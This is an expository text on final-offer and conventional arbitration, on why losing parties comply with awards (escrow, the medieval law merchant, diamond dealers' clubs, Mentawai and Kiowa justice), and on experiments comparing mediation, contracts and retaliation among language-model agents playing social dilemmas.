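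When a dispute covers several issues, the arbitrator may choose an offer for each issue separately or have to accept one side's whole package. In *An Analysis of Dual-Issue Final-Offer Arbitration*, Powers (2015) argues that packages lead to more moderate offers when the dispute is over two money issues that the parties value equally, contrary to critics' worry that packages could contain outrageous demands. If the standard deviation is 10 on each issue and the correlation between them is 0.5, his formulas put the best offers about 12.5 from the mean on each issue under separate decisions and about 10.9 under a package. A package is still slightly riskier overall because one side wins everything, which Powers sees as a further reason to settle.

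Offers may also arrive one at a time, since a party that files a case can include its offer. Yildiz, in *Nash meets Rubinstein in final-offer arbitration*, considers an arbitrator who chooses between two such offers by Nash's rule, so the second party knows exactly how the arbitrator will decide. Suppose the parties are dividing a prize of 1, both have a fallback of 0, and each further stage of the procedure reduces the value of the prize by a tenth. The first party should ask for about 0.526. The second could reject this and propose the mirror image, keeping 0.526 for itself, but after the delay that would be worth only 0.474, the same as it was offered. The second party would refuse a greedier offer. If the first party asks for 0.6, for example, the second can propose the mirror image and keep 0.6, which is worth 0.54 after the delay, more than the 0.4 it was offered.

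### The chilling effect

Final-offer arbitration was a response to a suspected flaw in conventional arbitration. If the parties expect the arbitrator to split the difference between their last positions, each has a reason to hold back concessions, because any concession would move the award against it. Fewer disputes then settle, which economists call the chilling effect.

Bolton and Katok cite substantial evidence that arbitrators don't simply split the difference between the parties' offers. If the award were always (*a* + *b*)/2, the seller would gain half a unit from every unit it added to its demand, without limit, so both sides should make infinitely extreme demands. The same would be true if the offers had even a small fixed weight in the award. Bazerman and Farber describe a more plausible arbitrator, who judges what is fair from the facts and gives the offers less weight when they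 look unreasonable.

Talks can also fail because both sides expect to win. Suppose arbitration costs each party 4, and both expect an award of 100. The seller will accept anything above 96 and the buyer will pay anything up to 104, so they have a range of 8 within which to settle. Bazerman and Farber call this range the contract zone. Its width is

(seller's cost + buyer's cost) + (award the buyer expects − award the seller expects).

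If the seller expects 105 and the buyer expects 95, the width is 8 − 10 = −2. The seller wants at least 101, but the buyer will pay at most 99, so they go to arbitration.

People do seem to be this optimistic. In a 1983 experiment by Margaret Neale and Max Bazerman, participants put the chance that the arbitrator would choose their final offer at 68% on average, although only half of all offers can win. With the best offers from the normal example, a seller would be this confident if it overestimated the arbitrator's likely award by almost half a standard deviation.

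Bazerman and Farber used this theory to compare the two procedures. Early studies had found more voluntary settlements under final-offer arbitration than under conventional arbitration. Bazerman and Farber calculated contract zones from estimates of how arbitrators behave, assuming that both sides had the same expectations. The zones were wider under conventional arbitration, so it should have led to more settlements. They concluded that optimism alone could not explain why talks fail. Later experiments, however, cast doubt on the early findings themselves.

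### How often talks fail under each procedure

Economists call the share of negotiations that end without a voluntary settlement the "dispute rate." "Failure rate" is clearer here, because even parties who settle are in dispute from the start.

In *An Experimental Comparison of Dispute Rates in Alternative Arbitration Systems*, Ashenfelter, Currie and colleagues (1990) replaced the human arbitrator with random draws from a fixed distribution. Pairs of participants made and revised demands until the demands matched or time ran out. They bargained first without arbitration and then with it. The final-offer treatment and one of three conventional treatments used the same distribution of fair awards, so the arbitrator was equally unpredictable in both.

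Talks failed less often when failure cost more money. They also failed less often under conventional arbitration when awards varied more, which suggests that the bargainers disliked risk. The version published in 1992 reports at least as many failures under final-offer arbitration as under comparable conventional arbitration, contrary to what most people then believed. Dorobiala and colleagues put the difference at 10 percentage points.

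Dickinson (2004), in *A Comparison of Conventional, Final-Offer, and "Combined" Arbitration for Dispute Resolution*, noted that participants in that experiment had learned about the arbitrator in different ways under different procedures, which could explain the gap. In his own experiment, he gave everyone the same kind of list of 100 past decisions. Forty-eight pairs of students bargained over $2 a round, with five rounds under each of four procedures. Talks failed least often when failure meant both got nothing, more often under conventional arbitration, and even more often under final-offer arbitration. The difference between the two kinds of arbitration was statistically clear only in his regression analysis.

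Dickinson's students failed to agree most often under a procedure that Brams and Merrill had designed to prevent such failures. *Binding Versus Final-Offer Arbitration* (1986) proposed that the arbitrator should choose the offer nearer to their preferred figure only if that figure lies between the two offers. Otherwise the figure itself becomes the award. A seller then gains nothing from a high demand when the arbitrator favours an even higher award, because it would get that award anyway. In theory this makes both sides offer the median, so they shouldn't need the arbitrator. Dickinson suggests that the students still failed to agree because they were too optimistic about the award.

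Dickinson also criticised the role-playing experiments behind some of the earlier claims for final-offer arbitration. Those experiments let people decide the awards however they liked, which makes differences between procedures hard to interpret. The newer results are closer to what Bazerman and Farber's contract zones would predict, but the results in Kritikos (2005), *The Impact of Compulsory Arbitration on Bargaining Behavior*, conflict with them. About 10% of talks failed without arbitration and a third failed under conventional arbitration, while final-offer arbitration raised the failure rate only slightly.

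Dorobiala and colleagues may have partly explained such disagreements. Most earlier experiments stopped the talks before the parties submitted their final offers. Under the default rules of the American Arbitration Association, the parties exchange final offers two weeks before the hearing, so they still have time to settle. Dorobiala and colleagues tested both procedures with 204 students, giving one side private information.

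In each of 1,530 negotiations, a claimant knew whether its case was strong, and the payer knew only that one case in three was strong. The arbitrator's preferred award lay between 50 and 300 cents in a weak case and between 250 and 500 cents in a strong one. Going to arbitration cost each side 75 cents. The payer made a single settlement offer, which the claimant could accept or refuse.

| | Predicted failure rate | Observed failure rate |
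|---|---|---|
| **Conventional arbitration** | 33% | 41% |
| **Final-offer, talks before the offers** | 33% | 56% |
| **Final-offer, talks after the offers** | 25% | 37% |

The gap between 37% and 41% could easily be chance, but the other differences are too large to be. Under conventional arbitration, a claimant with a weak case expects an award of 175 and pays 75 in costs, so it should settle for 100. If the parties submit final offers after the talks, the same claimant can expect 180 after costs by refusing to settle. The payer assumes that only claimants with strong cases refuse, so it offers 250. The arbitrator then has to choose between 250 and the claimant's 300, although the case is worth 175 on average.

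Payers often failed to allow for this. When talks came before the final offers, 27% of their settlement offers were between 100 and 179, enough for a weak case under conventional arbitration but too little here. When the final offers came first, the payer could learn something from the claimant's figure, though some claimants with weak cases bluffed. The timing of the final offers may therefore matter more than the choice between conventional and final-offer arbitration.

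### Whether parties come to depend on arbitration

In 1963, W. Willard Wirtz, then US Secretary of Labor, warned that parties would make a habit of arbitration to avoid the hard work of bargaining. Researchers call this the narcotic effect. They first tested for it by checking whether parties who had failed to settle once were more likely to fail again. In 1981, Richard Butler and Ronald Ehrenberg reanalysed data on police and firefighters and found this pattern in the early years, but in later years parties that had used the procedure were less likely to use it again.

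Bolton and Katok saw a problem with this test. Parties also learn from failures when there is no arbitrator, so the right comparison is how quickly they learn with and without one. They had students divide 100 chips with the same partner for twelve rounds. Each student proposed a division, saw the other's proposal, and either accepted it or insisted on their own. If both insisted, the talks failed. Both students then got nothing if there was no arbitration, and received random awards that they could predict only roughly if there was.

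| Procedure | Failures, rounds 1–6 | Failures, rounds 7–12 |
|---|---|---|
| **No arbitration throughout** | 18.0% | 6.7% |
| **Arbitration throughout, equal awards averaging 45 each** | 36.7% | 22.0% |
| **None at first, then awards of about 45 each** | 20.4% | 39.5% |
| **None at first, then awards of about 40 each** | 11.7% | 22.2% |
| **None at first, then about 50 to one player and the rest to the other** | 12.8% | 43.6% |
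| **None at first, then about 65 to one player and the rest to the other** | 14.1% | 67.3% |

In the pairs with arbitration throughout, the arbitrator could award neither player more than 50 chips. An even split was therefore at least as good as any award, yet failures to settle were more than twice as common in these pairs as in those without an arbitrator.

Players with access to an arbitrator did learn from failures, but more slowly. Each past failure cut the chance of another by about 16 percentage points without arbitration, compared with about 10 when an arbitrator was available. The players' opening demands were about 20 chips apart in both groups. After a failure, this gap shrank by more than 9 chips without arbitration and by fewer than 2 with it. The evidence on failures is less clear than the evidence on demands, because the difference in learning was not quite significant under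 the simplest of three statistical methods. Four other groups had an arbitrator only in the second half of the session. Three of them gave similar results, but the group with the biased arbitrator showed no clear slowdown in learning.

Arbitration seems to weaken the pressure on parties to learn how to settle, but using it once does not seem to make them more likely to use it again. *Is Arbitration Addictive?* tested for this effect directly and found no evidence of it in laboratory data and only weak evidence in wage talks between teachers and school boards in British Columbia.

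Bolton and Katok also review evidence from outside the laboratory. Police and firefighters in New Jersey settled more and more of their contracts without an award between 1978 and 1987, although arbitration was available throughout. In British Columbia, the failure rate in negotiations between teachers and school boards rose from about 3% in 1971 to over 60% in 1972. The two sides had agreed on a formula for pay rises in 1971, but it proved generous and the boards refused to use it again. The loss of that formula explains the sudden jump better than a growing dependence on arbitrators does.

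### What arbitration adds to retaliation, and what it costs

An arbitrator hears both sides before either suffers a loss, whereas a trader who retaliates acts on its own view of what happened. Arbitration is therefore most useful when the dispute began by accident. In the earlier example of two tit-for-tat traders with a three in four chance of another trade, the buyer loses about 1.14 and the seller about 2.86 in the feud after an honest mistake. Together they lose 4, as much as they would earn from one normal trade, so they would gain by paying any fee below 4 to an arbitrator who could prevent the feud.

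An award also limits the remedy. The retailer might respond to $80 worth of missing work by withholding the whole $200 or posting a review that drives away ten of the data firm's customers, whereas an arbitrator would award only the $80. The decision is meant to be final, so the data firm can't treat the refund as a new injury and retaliate. This ends the dispute only if the loser pays or can be made to pay.

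Fees limit which disputes are worth arbitrating, since nobody would pay $100 to recover $80. Awards written by language models might cost much less, which is one of their attractions. The parties can also drive up their own costs. *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents* (Ashenfelter and Dahl, 2003) studied a system of final-offer arbitration in which the parties could hire expert representatives. Early on, these experts may have made their clients more realistic. Over time nearly everyone hired one, mainly to sway the decision. This looks like another prisoner's dilemma, because each side gains by hiring an expert but the advantages largely cancel out when both do.

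Arbitrators also make mistakes. Suppose one examines every delivery, and holds a seller that skimped liable with probability *h* and a careful seller liable with probability *e*. If skimping saves the seller 1, an award of *A* deters it only when

(*h* − *e*)*A* ≥ 1.

With *h* at 0.9 and *e* at 0.1, an award of 1.25 is enough, and a careful seller loses 0.125 per delivery on average. With *h* at 0.7 and *e* at 0.3, the award has to be 2.5, and a careful seller loses 0.75. In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, the victim of a defection loses 2, so an award of 2.5 includes a penalty of 0.5 on top of compensation. A less accurate arbitrator has to punish more to deter as well, and more of that punishment falls on careful sellers.

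In Bolton and Katok's experiment, pairs with arbitration throughout failed to agree more than twice as often as pairs without it, but they lost less overall. A failure destroyed all 100 chips without arbitration and about 10 with it, so over the twelve rounds, pairs without an arbitrator lost about 12 chips a round and pairs with one lost about 3. Making arbitration less attractive didn't reduce losses. When the average award fell from about 45 to about 40, the failure rate dropped from 39.5% to 22.2%, but pairs lost so much more in each failure that their overall losses rose slightly.

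Those pairs had only chips to divide, so there was no better deal for an arbitrator to miss. In the dispute over the customer list, an award of $80 would leave the retailer to find someone else to do the work, even though a quick rerun of the one region it needed could have settled the dispute.

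## Why parties comply with a settlement or award

In some trades and societies, most losing parties pay an arbitration award without a court order. If awards depended entirely on courts, arbitration would be useless for small disputes. Suppose the arbitrator has ordered the data firm to return $80, and the firm has not paid. The retailer could ask a court to enforce the award, but a lawyer would cost more than $80, and the firm may be abroad or have nothing a court could seize.

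### Settlements that both sides prefer to keep

A losing party may pay because continuing the dispute would leave it worse off. In the feud between two tit-for-tat traders with a three in four chance of another trade, the seller whose slip started the feud stands to lose about 2.86 compared with normal trade. The buyer lost 2 from the slip. If the seller pays the buyer 2 before the next trade and the buyer goes back to cooperating, the seller is about 0.86 better off than in the feud.

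Mediated settlements have an advantage in securing compliance, because a party that prefers to fight will not sign one. An arbitrator's award does not require the parties to agree to its terms, so a strong party may do better by ignoring it.

The settlement also has to remain attractive to both sides until they have carried it out. If the data firm reruns one region tonight and the retailer promises to pay next month, the retailer will have the list before it pays and may then decide not to. The firms can reduce this risk by splitting the job into four regions, with the retailer paying $50 on delivery of each. The retailer can then cheat the data firm of at most $50, and if it does so before the last region, it loses the rest of the list. After the last delivery, only the prospect of later orders gives the retailer a reason to pay the final $50.

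### Escrow and automatic execution

Escrow removes the loser's choice about whether to comply. If a third party has held the retailer's $200 since the order, it can carry out the award by returning $80 to the retailer and paying $120 to the data firm, without needing the data firm's cooperation or threatening it.

Escrow can pay out only what it holds. If the faulty list led the retailer to mail $1,000 worth of unnecessary catalogues, the $200 would leave most of the loss uncovered unless the data firm had made a deposit too. Deposits also tie up money. At 10% annual interest, holding $200 for 30 days costs about $1.64, which is trivial for one order, but a firm with 500 such deposits has $100,000 it can't use, at a cost of about $820 a month.

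Whoever holds the money could keep it. A common safeguard requires signatures from two of the three parties (buyer, seller and arbitrator) before any money moves. The buyer and seller can settle without the arbitrator, and the arbitrator can't take the money alone, although it could still collude with one side.

With automatic execution, a program releases the money as soon as a stated condition is met. For the customer list, the condition might be that no two rows are identical. The data firm's file meets that condition, so the program would have paid the full $200, and the retailer would now be trying to recover it. Automatic execution works well when a program can check what matters, such as whether a file arrived by Friday. In other cases, the parties can make the arbitrator's signed decision the condition, so that the program handles only the payment.

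### A judge without police

Many trades involve no deposit. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) asked how medieval merchants could trust one another when a cheat could leave town. Merchants had their own commercial code, the law merchant, and private judges to apply it, but these judges could do little to a merchant from a distant city once he had gone home.

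In their model, traders play a prisoner's dilemma with a new partner every time. Two honest traders gain 1 each, and two cheats gain nothing. A trader who cheats an honest partner gains *a*, which is more than 1, and the victim suffers a loss.

If everyone knew how everyone else had behaved, this would not require a judge. Each trader could cheat or avoid anyone who had recently cheated somebody else, and the prospect of this would keep traders honest even if no pair ever met twice. But if traders know only their own past dealings, nobody can respond to a partner's record, so everybody cheats. A judge can solve the problem by keeping a very short record. Each trade then goes through six steps:

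1. **Query.** Before trading, each party can pay *Q* to ask the judge whether its partner has any unpaid judgments.
2. **Trade.** The two parties choose whether to be honest or to cheat.
3. **Complaint.** A victim that made a query can complain, at a cost of *C*.
4. **Judgment.** If the complaint is valid, the judge awards the victim *J*.
5. **Payment.** The loser pays or refuses. Nobody can force it to pay.
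6. **Record.** The judge permanently records any judgment that remains unpaid.

Traders in good standing make a query and deal honestly with partners who have also made one and have clean records. They cheat everyone else, which Milgrom and colleagues say can stand for refusing to trade. Victims complain, and losers pay. Let *f*(*J*) be what it costs the loser to deliver *J*, including anything lost in the transfer, and let *d* be the weight a trader gives to the next trade, which can stand for the chance that there will be one. No trader gains by departing from these rules if

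(1 − *Q*)*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ *f*(*J*) ≥ the larger of *a* − 1 and *f*(*C*).

The left-hand side is the value of a clean record. A trader who pays the award can expect 1 − *Q* from each later trade, while one who refuses can expect nothing. The loser will therefore refuse to pay an award that costs more than this value. The award must also cost the loser at least *a* − 1, the extra gain from cheating. Victims will complain only if the award brings them at least *C*.

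Suppose *a* is 3, a query costs 0.25, a complaint costs 1, and nothing is lost in the transfer. If *d* is 0.8, a clean record is worth 0.75 × 4 = 3, so any award between 2 and 3 will work. If *d* is 0.7, a clean record is worth only 1.75, and the system fails because an award large enough to deter cheating would be too large for the loser to pay voluntarily.

The arrangement can work even under severe conditions. In one of Milgrom and colleagues' examples, cheating brings seven times the profit of honest trade, a query costs a third of the honest profit, a complaint costs three times the honest profit, and half of whatever the loser pays is lost in transfer. Traders still behave honestly if *d* is at least 0.9. The only cost they regularly pay is the query fee, because nobody cheats and so nobody complains.

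The model also avoids second-order free riding, in which traders leave it to others to punish cheats. A trader who skips the query saves *Q* but can't complain if its partner cheats, and the partner, knowing that no query was made, will cheat. Avoiding a trader with an unpaid judgment is no sacrifice either, because such a trader has no good name left to protect and can be expected to cheat.

The judge could abuse this power by threatening to report an honest trader as a defaulter unless it pays a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues describe an equilibrium in which the threat fails because a trader who pays once expects to face the same demand before every later trade. With *a* at 3, *Q* at 0.25 and *d* at 0.8, a trader who gives in can earn at most 2.75 minus the bribe, by cheating today, and expects nothing afterwards. A trader who refuses misses one trade but keeps a future worth 3, so the judge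 gains nothing from the threat and loses a fee. The model does not resolve the harder problem of a defaulter who pays the judge to hide an unpaid judgment.

Historians dispute whether medieval trade worked this way. Milgrom and colleagues drew on the Champagne fairs, the leading centre of European trade for much of the twelfth and thirteenth centuries. Merchants did not have to make queries at the fairs, which admitted only those in good standing. *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (Edwards and Ogilvie, 2012) concludes that public institutions enforced contracts there. Even Milgrom and colleagues write that the fairs jailed merchants caught cheating on the spot. The fairs are therefore weak evidence that private judges can work without public enforcement, though the logic of the model doesn't depend on them.

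### How large an award a loser will pay

The payment condition is simpler if nothing is lost in the transfer. Let *V* be the gain per period from being in good standing, after any fees. A loser who pays keeps a chance *d* of gaining *V* in the next period, *d*² in the one after that, and so on. It will therefore pay as long as

*J* ≤ *dV*/(1 − *d*).

When *V* is 1 and *d* is 0.8, the limit is 0.8/0.2 = 4. It falls to 1 if *d* is 0.5 and rises to 9 if *d* is 0.9. For example, a data firm that earns an extra $20 a month from its good name and has an 80% chance each month of staying in business for another will pay up to $80, which just covers the arbitrator's award.

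An award above the limit brings the victim nothing, because the loser is better off leaving than paying. According to Milgrom and colleagues, judges at the Champagne fairs had to keep awards below what a merchant could expect to gain from future fairs. The limit restricts how far an arbitrator can make up for poor detection by raising awards. If cheating gains 1 and only one case in five leads to an award, the award has to be 5 to deter cheating, but no loser would pay that if the limit is 4. Instalments help a loser that is short of cash, but they don't raise the total it can be expected to pay, because it can still leave partway through.

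The condition doesn't depend on whether the award was correct. An honest firm that loses because of an arbitrator's mistake has the same reason to pay as one that cheated. That helps end disputes, but prompt payment isn't evidence that the arbitrators are deciding well.

### Cheap new identities

A loser might also refuse to pay and come back under a new name. If a new name costs *K* and partners treat newcomers like anyone in good standing, the loser compares the award with *K* instead of with its whole future. It will pay only when

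*J* ≤ the smaller of *K* and *dV*/(1 − *d*).

If parties can freely change their names, no loser pays anything, however much it values later trade, because it can keep trading under a new name. A software agent that lasts for one task has similarly little reason to pay unless its partners can trace it to its principal.

A community can make new names costly by charging an entry fee or by giving newcomers a trial period in which they earn little. Suppose a newcomer gains nothing for *n* periods. Changing names then costs a defaulter

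*dV*(1 − *d*ⁿ)/(1 − *d*).

With *V* at 1 and *d* at 0.8, one trial period can enforce an award of at most 0.8. Four trial periods are needed to make a loser pay 2, the victim's full loss in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. Honest newcomers have to go through the same four periods, so they bear part of the burden of this protection.

### Diamond dealers

The diamond trade has used several of these devices together. Bernstein's *Opting Out of the Legal System* (1992) studied the New York Diamond Dealers Club, which then had about 2,000 members. Members handled about 80% of the rough diamonds entering the United States, so losing access to the club seriously harmed a dealer.

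Members had to agree to bring their diamond disputes with one another to the club's arbitrators. A member who went to court instead faced a fine or expulsion, unless the club had declined the case. The club belonged to a federation of twenty exchanges around the world. Each had to enforce the others' awards as far as local law allowed, so a dealer could not escape an award by moving to another exchange.

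The club kept awards secret as long as the loser paid promptly. The law merchant's record similarly contained only unpaid judgments. A dealer who had misread an order or made an honest mistake could pay and keep a good reputation. Gossip is less precise, and the club's bulletin boards carried letters from dealers who said that baseless rumours had harmed them.

It was hard to return to the club under another name. Applicants needed two years in the industry, and the club displayed their photographs for ten days so that members could object. New members paid $5,000 and spent two years on probation. A dealer from out of town could trade in the hall only if a member agreed to cover any liabilities the dealer incurred there. In return, the member could collect 1% of the dealer's sales and purchases. The dealer could therefore trade without a local reputation, because a member who had one stood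 to lose money.

Public courts still played a part in this system by refusing to hear disputes that members had agreed to arbitrate, which made it harder for members to avoid the club's procedure.

Richman's *An Autopsy of Cooperation* reports that trust among diamond merchants has eroded and that they have lost confidence in the industry's arbitration. Another paper by Richman explains that trust matters so much in this business because diamonds are small, valuable and easy to hide, so a dealer who buys on credit could disappear with them. Families that expect to stay in the trade for generations have more to lose by stealing, but relying on them also excludes outsiders.

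### Rulings that coordinate a boycott

The law merchant's customers lack information about what happened. In other cases, customers may know what happened but disagree about whether it was wrong. For example, every buyer in a market might know that the data firm left near-matches in a file, but only some might consider this a breach.

Such disagreement can prevent a boycott. Suppose the data firm has two large customers. If both stop ordering, the firm improves its work and each customer gains 2. A customer that boycotts alone loses 1 and changes nothing, while one that keeps ordering gets 0. Boycotting is worthwhile only if the other customer is at least one-third likely to join. A customer that puts that chance at one-quarter will keep ordering, even if it thinks the firm behaved badly. If a public ruling raises the chance to nine-tenths, boycotting is worth 1.7 on average.

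Hadfield and Weingast (2012), in *What is Law?*, build a model of legal order on this idea. Their model has no central enforcer, and only collective punishment deters wrongdoers, as individuals separately decide to stop dealing with them. Each individual uses a shared classification of what counts as wrong to judge when others are likely to act. Their examples of order without a central enforcer include medieval Iceland and Gold Rush California.

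This account explains why it can matter that a ruling is public and comes from one recognised body. If two tribunals disagree about near-matches, a customer can't tell which one the other customers will follow. The account also explains why customers might act on a ruling they disagree with, since they care about what others will do. But joining in must still be worthwhile for them. A customer that expects most rulings to go against its interests will stop taking part, which weakens the boycott.

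In a later paper, Hadfield and Weingast criticise explanations of the rule of law that rely on an authority able to impose penalties or on a natural taste for fairness. Many societies have had to build legal order without such an authority, and a taste for fairness itself needs explaining. Their own account assumes neither, but it still includes a sanction, which ordinary traders carry out instead of police.

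### Starting with a small penalty

Exclusion is a blunt sanction, and it deprives the community of a trading partner. Elinor Ostrom found milder sanctions in communities that had managed shared pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems for generations. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she identified eight design principles common to the successful ones. Two of them deal directly with disputes. Members have quick, inexpensive local ways to settle conflicts, and rule-breakers face graduated sanctions, which start small and increase with the seriousness and repetition of the offence.

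The two principles support each other. Even people who want to follow a rule may disagree about what it requires, for example whether sending a child to help clear a canal counts as a day's work. A cheap hearing can settle such a question before anyone feels cheated. A small first fine reminds an offender of the rule and shows others that someone is paying attention. A heavy fine on someone who broke the rule in an emergency may make them less willing to comply in future. Offenders are also more likely to pay a small fine voluntarily.

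Bernstein found a similar pattern in a later study of the cotton industry. A trader who had been let down might refuse to deal with the other side for a set period or spread a little negative gossip, and then cooperate again. Several mills said they tried to settle first and went to arbitration only if that failed. The industry's arbitrators worked quickly and cheaply, and Bernstein reports that traders widely respected their awards and complied promptly. The system had lasted since the mid-1800s.

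### Paying for a stolen pig

The Mentawai, who grow crops, raise pigs and hunt in the rainforest of Siberut Island, Indonesia, settle most wrongs with a payment called *tulou*. By custom, the offender pays twice the value of what they took or destroyed, half to replace the loss and half as a penalty.

For *Evidence for third-party mediation but not punishment in Mentawai justice*, Singh and Garfield (2022) collected details of 444 cases through interviews and a year of fieldwork, and analysed the 302 that met their standards.

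| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| **A third party punished the offender** | 0 of 302 |
| **The offender made no payment** | 51 of 298 |
| **The victim's side seized goods after a refusal** | 4 |
| **A mediator took part** | 108 of 217 |
| **The mediator came from neither side's clan** | 53 of 71 |

The totals differ because some details were missing, and the last row covers only cases with mediators from outside the government. Disputants usually turned to elders and shamans, especially when the wrong was serious. Mediators went back and forth between the sides or led a joint meeting, but they seem to have had no power to enforce a payment.

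In one case, a man's deer trap accidentally killed a cow worth about ten large pigs. Two local officials led the negotiations in front of about thirty people. The owner first demanded two cows, a chainsaw and much else. After two and a half hours, he had dropped the chainsaw and one of the cows. The trapper's clan agreed to hand over pigs, cooking pots, trees and gardens, and to save up for the remaining cow. The clan had reason both to value peace and to fear violence. The owner's eldest son said he wanted good relations between the families, but an older cousin of the trapper warned his relatives that after another mistake, "they will slash us."

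Singh and Garfield could not measure whether people who refused to pay lost standing in the community. They also left out cases that ended in something other than payment or nonpayment, such as those in which the victim struck back. This omission may make Mentawai justice look more peaceful than it is. The results are therefore better evidence that outsiders rarely punish than that people comply without fear of retaliation.

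Fitouchi and Singh (2023), in *Punitive justice serves to restore reciprocal cooperation in three small-scale societies*, extend this work using the same 302 Mentawai cases. They ask why a victim would demand a penalty as well as compensation. Replacing a stolen pig repairs the loss, but the victim may still expect the thief to steal again. An added penalty makes another theft less likely, so the victim can safely resume cooperation. But if the penalty is too heavy, the thief may abandon the relationship or retaliate. On this view, a proportionate penalty helps repair the relationship between offender and victim, and it may also help enforce the community's rules.

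Responses to inadequate payment fit this explanation. One man cut another's rattan palm, and the victim demanded a large iron pot worth about 1,000,000 rupiah. The offender gave him a coconut tree worth a tenth of that, and the victim concluded that the offender wasn't interested in friendship. The small payment suggested that the offender put a low value on future dealings (*V* in the payment condition). In an older story, a clan killed a pig and refused to pay, and the pig's owner killed two of the clan's members.

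Fitouchi and Singh also examined 91 wrongs among the Kiowa, bison hunters of the American Great Plains, using interviews an anthropologist conducted in 1935. Third parties punished the offender in six cases and credibly threatened to in two more, but they stepped in to make peace in 34. They did so in 17 of the 23 cases that escalated into a fight, compared with 17 of the 65 that did not.

Fitouchi and Singh predicted that compensation would be more common than simply harming the offender, but Kiowa victims received compensation in only 23 cases, while somebody harmed the offender in 42. Ten cases involved both. Restoring the relationship evidently wasn't the only thing that mattered to the Kiowa.

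The Kiowa also had a way to make a settlement last. A religious specialist could offer a peace pipe to the angrier party, without saying who was right. Smoking it was an oath to take no further revenge. Specialists brought the pipe in 17 cases, and the parties accepted it in 14. Anyone who broke the oath faced ostracism, and the Kiowa believed that person would also suffer bad luck and eventually die. Third parties generally left adultery to the people involved, but they could punish someone for breaking a settlement. When one man shot arrows at his wife's lover after smoking the pipe, a band leader was ready to fight him for it.

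Relationships between the parties affected payment in different ways. Among the Mentawai, the odds of a payment were only about 0.56 times as high when both sides belonged to the same clan. One reason may be that relatives often let a wrong pass. A man who suspected his great-uncle of stealing a pig and selling it back to him dropped the matter, saying that they were the only two members of their clan in the village. The payment condition applies only when the victim demands payment, so it can still hold even though relatives have more to lose from a quarrel and so more reason to pay. A British official who worked among the Nuer of South Sudan, by contrast, observed that more distantly related parties owed larger payments but were less likely to settle the wrong at all.

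### When compliance needs no sanction

A refund from escrow requires no sanction because the loser doesn't hold the money and so can't refuse to return it. A settlement also requires none if each side would follow its terms anyway. For example, two firms that mainly want to avoid another misunderstanding would follow an agreement on what "duplicates" will mean in future orders. But the money has to be in escrow before the dispute, and many settlements require one side to give something up after it has received what it wanted.

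The other arrangements rely on the threat of a loss. Diamond dealers could lose access to the exchanges, and a Mentawai offender who refused to pay risked a seizure of goods or a feud. An acting mediator's plan includes what it will do to those who decline to take part. The law merchant also depends on the threat of exclusion, although nobody is ever excluded in the model.

In most of these arrangements, though, the sanction is for refusing to pay, not for the original act. That makes it much easier to tell who should be sanctioned. An outsider may never learn whether the data firm skimped, misread the order or had its file corrupted on the way, but it can easily check whether the firm has paid $80. An honest firm that loses its case can also avoid the sanction by paying, which would be impossible if the retailer had punished it as soon as the faulty list arrived.

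## Experiments comparing mediation and sanctions among language model agents

Merchants and villagers keep settlements partly because they fear exclusion or revenge. Language models may respond differently to these threats, so researchers have begun to compare how they behave under several arrangements. Tewolde and colleagues tested a mediator that acts on the agents' behalf against repeated play, reputation and contracts. They did not test costly punishment, so the only sanction in their repeated and reputation games is retaliation.

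### Six models, four games

The models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, the small open model Qwen3-30B, and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before answering and one that doesn't. The researchers told each model to maximise its own points and gave the actions neutral labels to keep the models from recognising a famous game. Every combination of models played each game three times under most arrangements, and the experiment produced more than 50,000 decisions.

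One game was the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used above. The others were:

- **Traveller's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices match, each seller earns that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus 2, and the other earns the lower price minus 2. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, which drives both down to 2.
- **Trust game.** An investor who has already put $1 into a business decides whether to add $4. The business turns every dollar into four, and its owner decides whether to share the proceeds equally or keep everything.
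- **Public goods game.** Each of three players keeps or contributes one unit. Contributions grow by half, and all three players share the result equally.

For mediation, each agent first proposed a plan for what the mediator would do on behalf of the agents that delegated to it, depending on how many did. Each agent then approved as many plans as it liked. The plan with the most approvals won, with ties broken at random, and each agent chose whether to delegate to that mediator or act for itself. The agents proposed and voted on contracts in the same way. A contract set payments between the agents based on their actions, and it took effect only if all of them accepted it.

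### Why each arrangement can support cooperation

Tewolde and colleagues bring known results together in one theorem. Let *s*\* be a Nash equilibrium of the original game, such as mutual defection, and let *a* be a combination of actions that gives every player more:

*u*ᵢ(*a*) > *u*ᵢ(*s*\*) for every player *i*,

where *u*ᵢ is player *i*'s payoff. Under mediation or contracts, the players can then obtain the payoffs from *a* in a subgame perfect equilibrium. This is a set of strategies from which no player would gain by departing at any point in the game, even at points that play never reaches, so it can't rest on empty threats. The same holds for repeated play and for a detailed form of reputation if another round is likely enough.

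For mediation, the proof uses a plan in which the mediator plays *a* if everyone delegates and otherwise plays its clients' parts of *s*\*. A player that stays out can get at most *u*ᵢ(*s*\*), which is less than it would get by delegating. The proof then works backwards to show that if the players will delegate only to this mediator, each does best by voting for this plan and, before that, by proposing it.

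Under a contract, each player that does its part of *a* collects a payment from every other player. In the prisoner's dilemma with a payment of 2, the payments cancel out if both players cooperate. If only one defects, it pays the other 2, which works like the compensation described earlier. Each player is then better off cooperating, whatever the other does.

Repeated play relies on retaliation. If *G* is the most a player can gain by defecting once, and *d* is the chance of another round, the players can sustain *a* when

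*G* ≤ [*d*/(1 − *d*)] × [*u*ᵢ(*a*) − *u*ᵢ(*s*\*)].

The table applies this condition to the four games.

| | Each gets if all defect | Each gets if all cooperate | Most a lone defector can get | Lowest *d* that sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0.5 |
| **Traveller's dilemma** | 2 | 5 | 6 | 0.25 |
| **Trust game** | 4 | 10 | 20 | 0.625 |
| **Public goods game** | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.5 |

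In the main experiment *d* was 0.8, well above every threshold. Besides a long future, reputation requires agents to know about their partner's earlier partners as well as the partner. Agents change partners each round, and without this information they can't tell a cheat from an agent that defected to punish a cheat.

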